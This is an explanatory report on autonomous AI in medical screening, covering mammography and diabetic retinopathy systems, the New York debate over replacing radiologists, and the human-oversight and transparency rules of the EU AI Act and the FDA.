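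Finally, the published results don't include cancers that appear only between screening visits or at the next one. Including them can change the results a great deal. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at screening, Google's system caught 91.3% of them. When they followed the women for 39 months and included later cancers, the system had caught 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. Many of the later cancers were probably too small for anyone to see at the first visit, so the fair comparison is between later cancers that follow unread examinations and those that follow examinations read by two radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women in their study for two to three years.

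A clinic can't monitor a system like this just by rereading a few of its normal results. At the PRAIM rate of 1.7 cancers per 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 unread examinations would usually contain none. Radiologists would have to reread about 58,000 to expect ten cancers, and only on that scale would a doubling of the rate, to about 20 cancers, begin to stand out from chance. Rereading is still a worthwhile check for gross failures, but most of the early warning has to come from indirect signals like those ATMON tracks.

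### Retinal screening in the United States

Vara describes IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, as the first autonomous AI in diagnostic imaging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 for adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff in a primary care practice photograph both eyes. The software then recommends seeing an eye specialist, recommends another test in 12 months, or reports that the photographs aren't good enough. No specialist has to read the images before the patient gets the result.

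The authorisation followed a trial with 900 participants at ten primary care sites. The software caught about 87% of the people who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of the others, both above targets set in advance. Its results were checked against those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images of the same eyes. Unlike PRAIM, this trial measured the software's own decisions on photographs taken by ordinary practice staff, as in its later use. The trial was far smaller than PRAIM, with about 200 diseased participants, so it provided little evidence about rare kinds of failure.

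Explanations seem to have played only a small part. The developers had built the software around separate detectors for the signs that doctors look for, such as small areas of bleeding, and argued that this made it easier to understand than a network that goes straight from image to diagnosis. Under the FDA's conditions for this type of software, the maker must document the algorithm, test it under the expected conditions of use, and report its performance with confidence intervals. The maker must also measure how much results vary with the camera and the operator, and train the people who take the photographs, but the conditions don't require an explanation of each result.

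A clinic like the nurse's could follow much of this model. The software rejects poor photographs, the clinic knows the software's error rates in advance, and patients come back every year, which gives another chance to find missed disease. Repeat screening works for a slow disease like early retinopathy but much less well for a fast-growing cancer.

### The dispute in New York

In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel that hospitals could already replace many radiologists with AI if regulators allowed it. He wanted AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business in *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*. He expected major savings and better access to screening. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with a tight budget,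 agreed and called it a potential game-changer.

David Lubarsky, the head of another New York hospital network, said that the AI his hospitals use is better than human readers. In women who aren't at high risk, he said, its negative results are wrong only about three times in 10,000. That rate is low mostly because cancer is rare. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, calling everyone normal would be wrong 60 times in 10,000, so being wrong three times would mean missing about one cancer in 20. This may well be better than a radiologist, but we can't tell without the radiologists' own rate in the same women.

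Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that reading by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients, and that administrators were falling for the claims of AI companies. The PRAIM results suggest that his prediction is too strong for examinations that a well-tested system classifies as clearly normal. His warning is more convincing for a hospital that removes radiologists before testing the system on its own patients and machines, as the recall rates in London show.

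Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings at a radiology meeting in April, which AuntMinnie's *ARRS* covered. He said radiology staff account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. He also said the technology wasn't ready, and mentioned hallucinations, missing infrastructure and regulation. Hallucinations are a serious problem for models that write reports, but much less so for a CNN that only assigns a score.

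American breast radiologists were more measured about Vara's certificate. Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, quotes Amy Patel, who doesn't think autonomous screening is a bad idea in itself but asks whether the evidence and regulations are strong enough to remove the human reader. Another panellist, Wendie Berg, worried that autonomous screening could sharply reduce radiologists' pay, since many earn much of their income from screening. Hospital managers and AI companies also have money at stake, which is a reason to give error counts more weight than either side's predictions.

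Some arrangements fall between full human checking and none. According to Hall, the company Lunit announced in September 2026 that its software would act as an autonomous second reader in Stockholm. If the software replaces one of two human readers, a radiologist still sees every mammogram.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies many medical AI systems as high-risk, and its Article 14 requires that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, overrule that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness doesn't guarantee that they will resist this bias, and the article sets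 no test of whether they do.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to check each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border control. The lack of such a rule for medical images suggests that the Act could allow mammograms to go unread by a person if people supervise the system in other ways. Vara says that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the Act will require, but this is the company's interpretation, and it depends on people being able to understand and act on what ATMON reports.

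These obligations don't apply yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product law already gives the same protection, so the requirements for medical devices could still change.

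The Act is fairly general about explanation. Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account when interpreting an output. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to the stand-alone systems on the Act's list, so it would not normally cover a mammography device.

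In 2024, the US FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They recommend telling users what a device is for, how its makers developed it, how well it performs and, when available, the logic behind its output. American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a saliency map to a retina classifier wouldn't free it from the FDA's requirements.

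Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's rules require saliency maps. A developer could offer them as one way to help people interpret an output, but would still have to show how the system performs.
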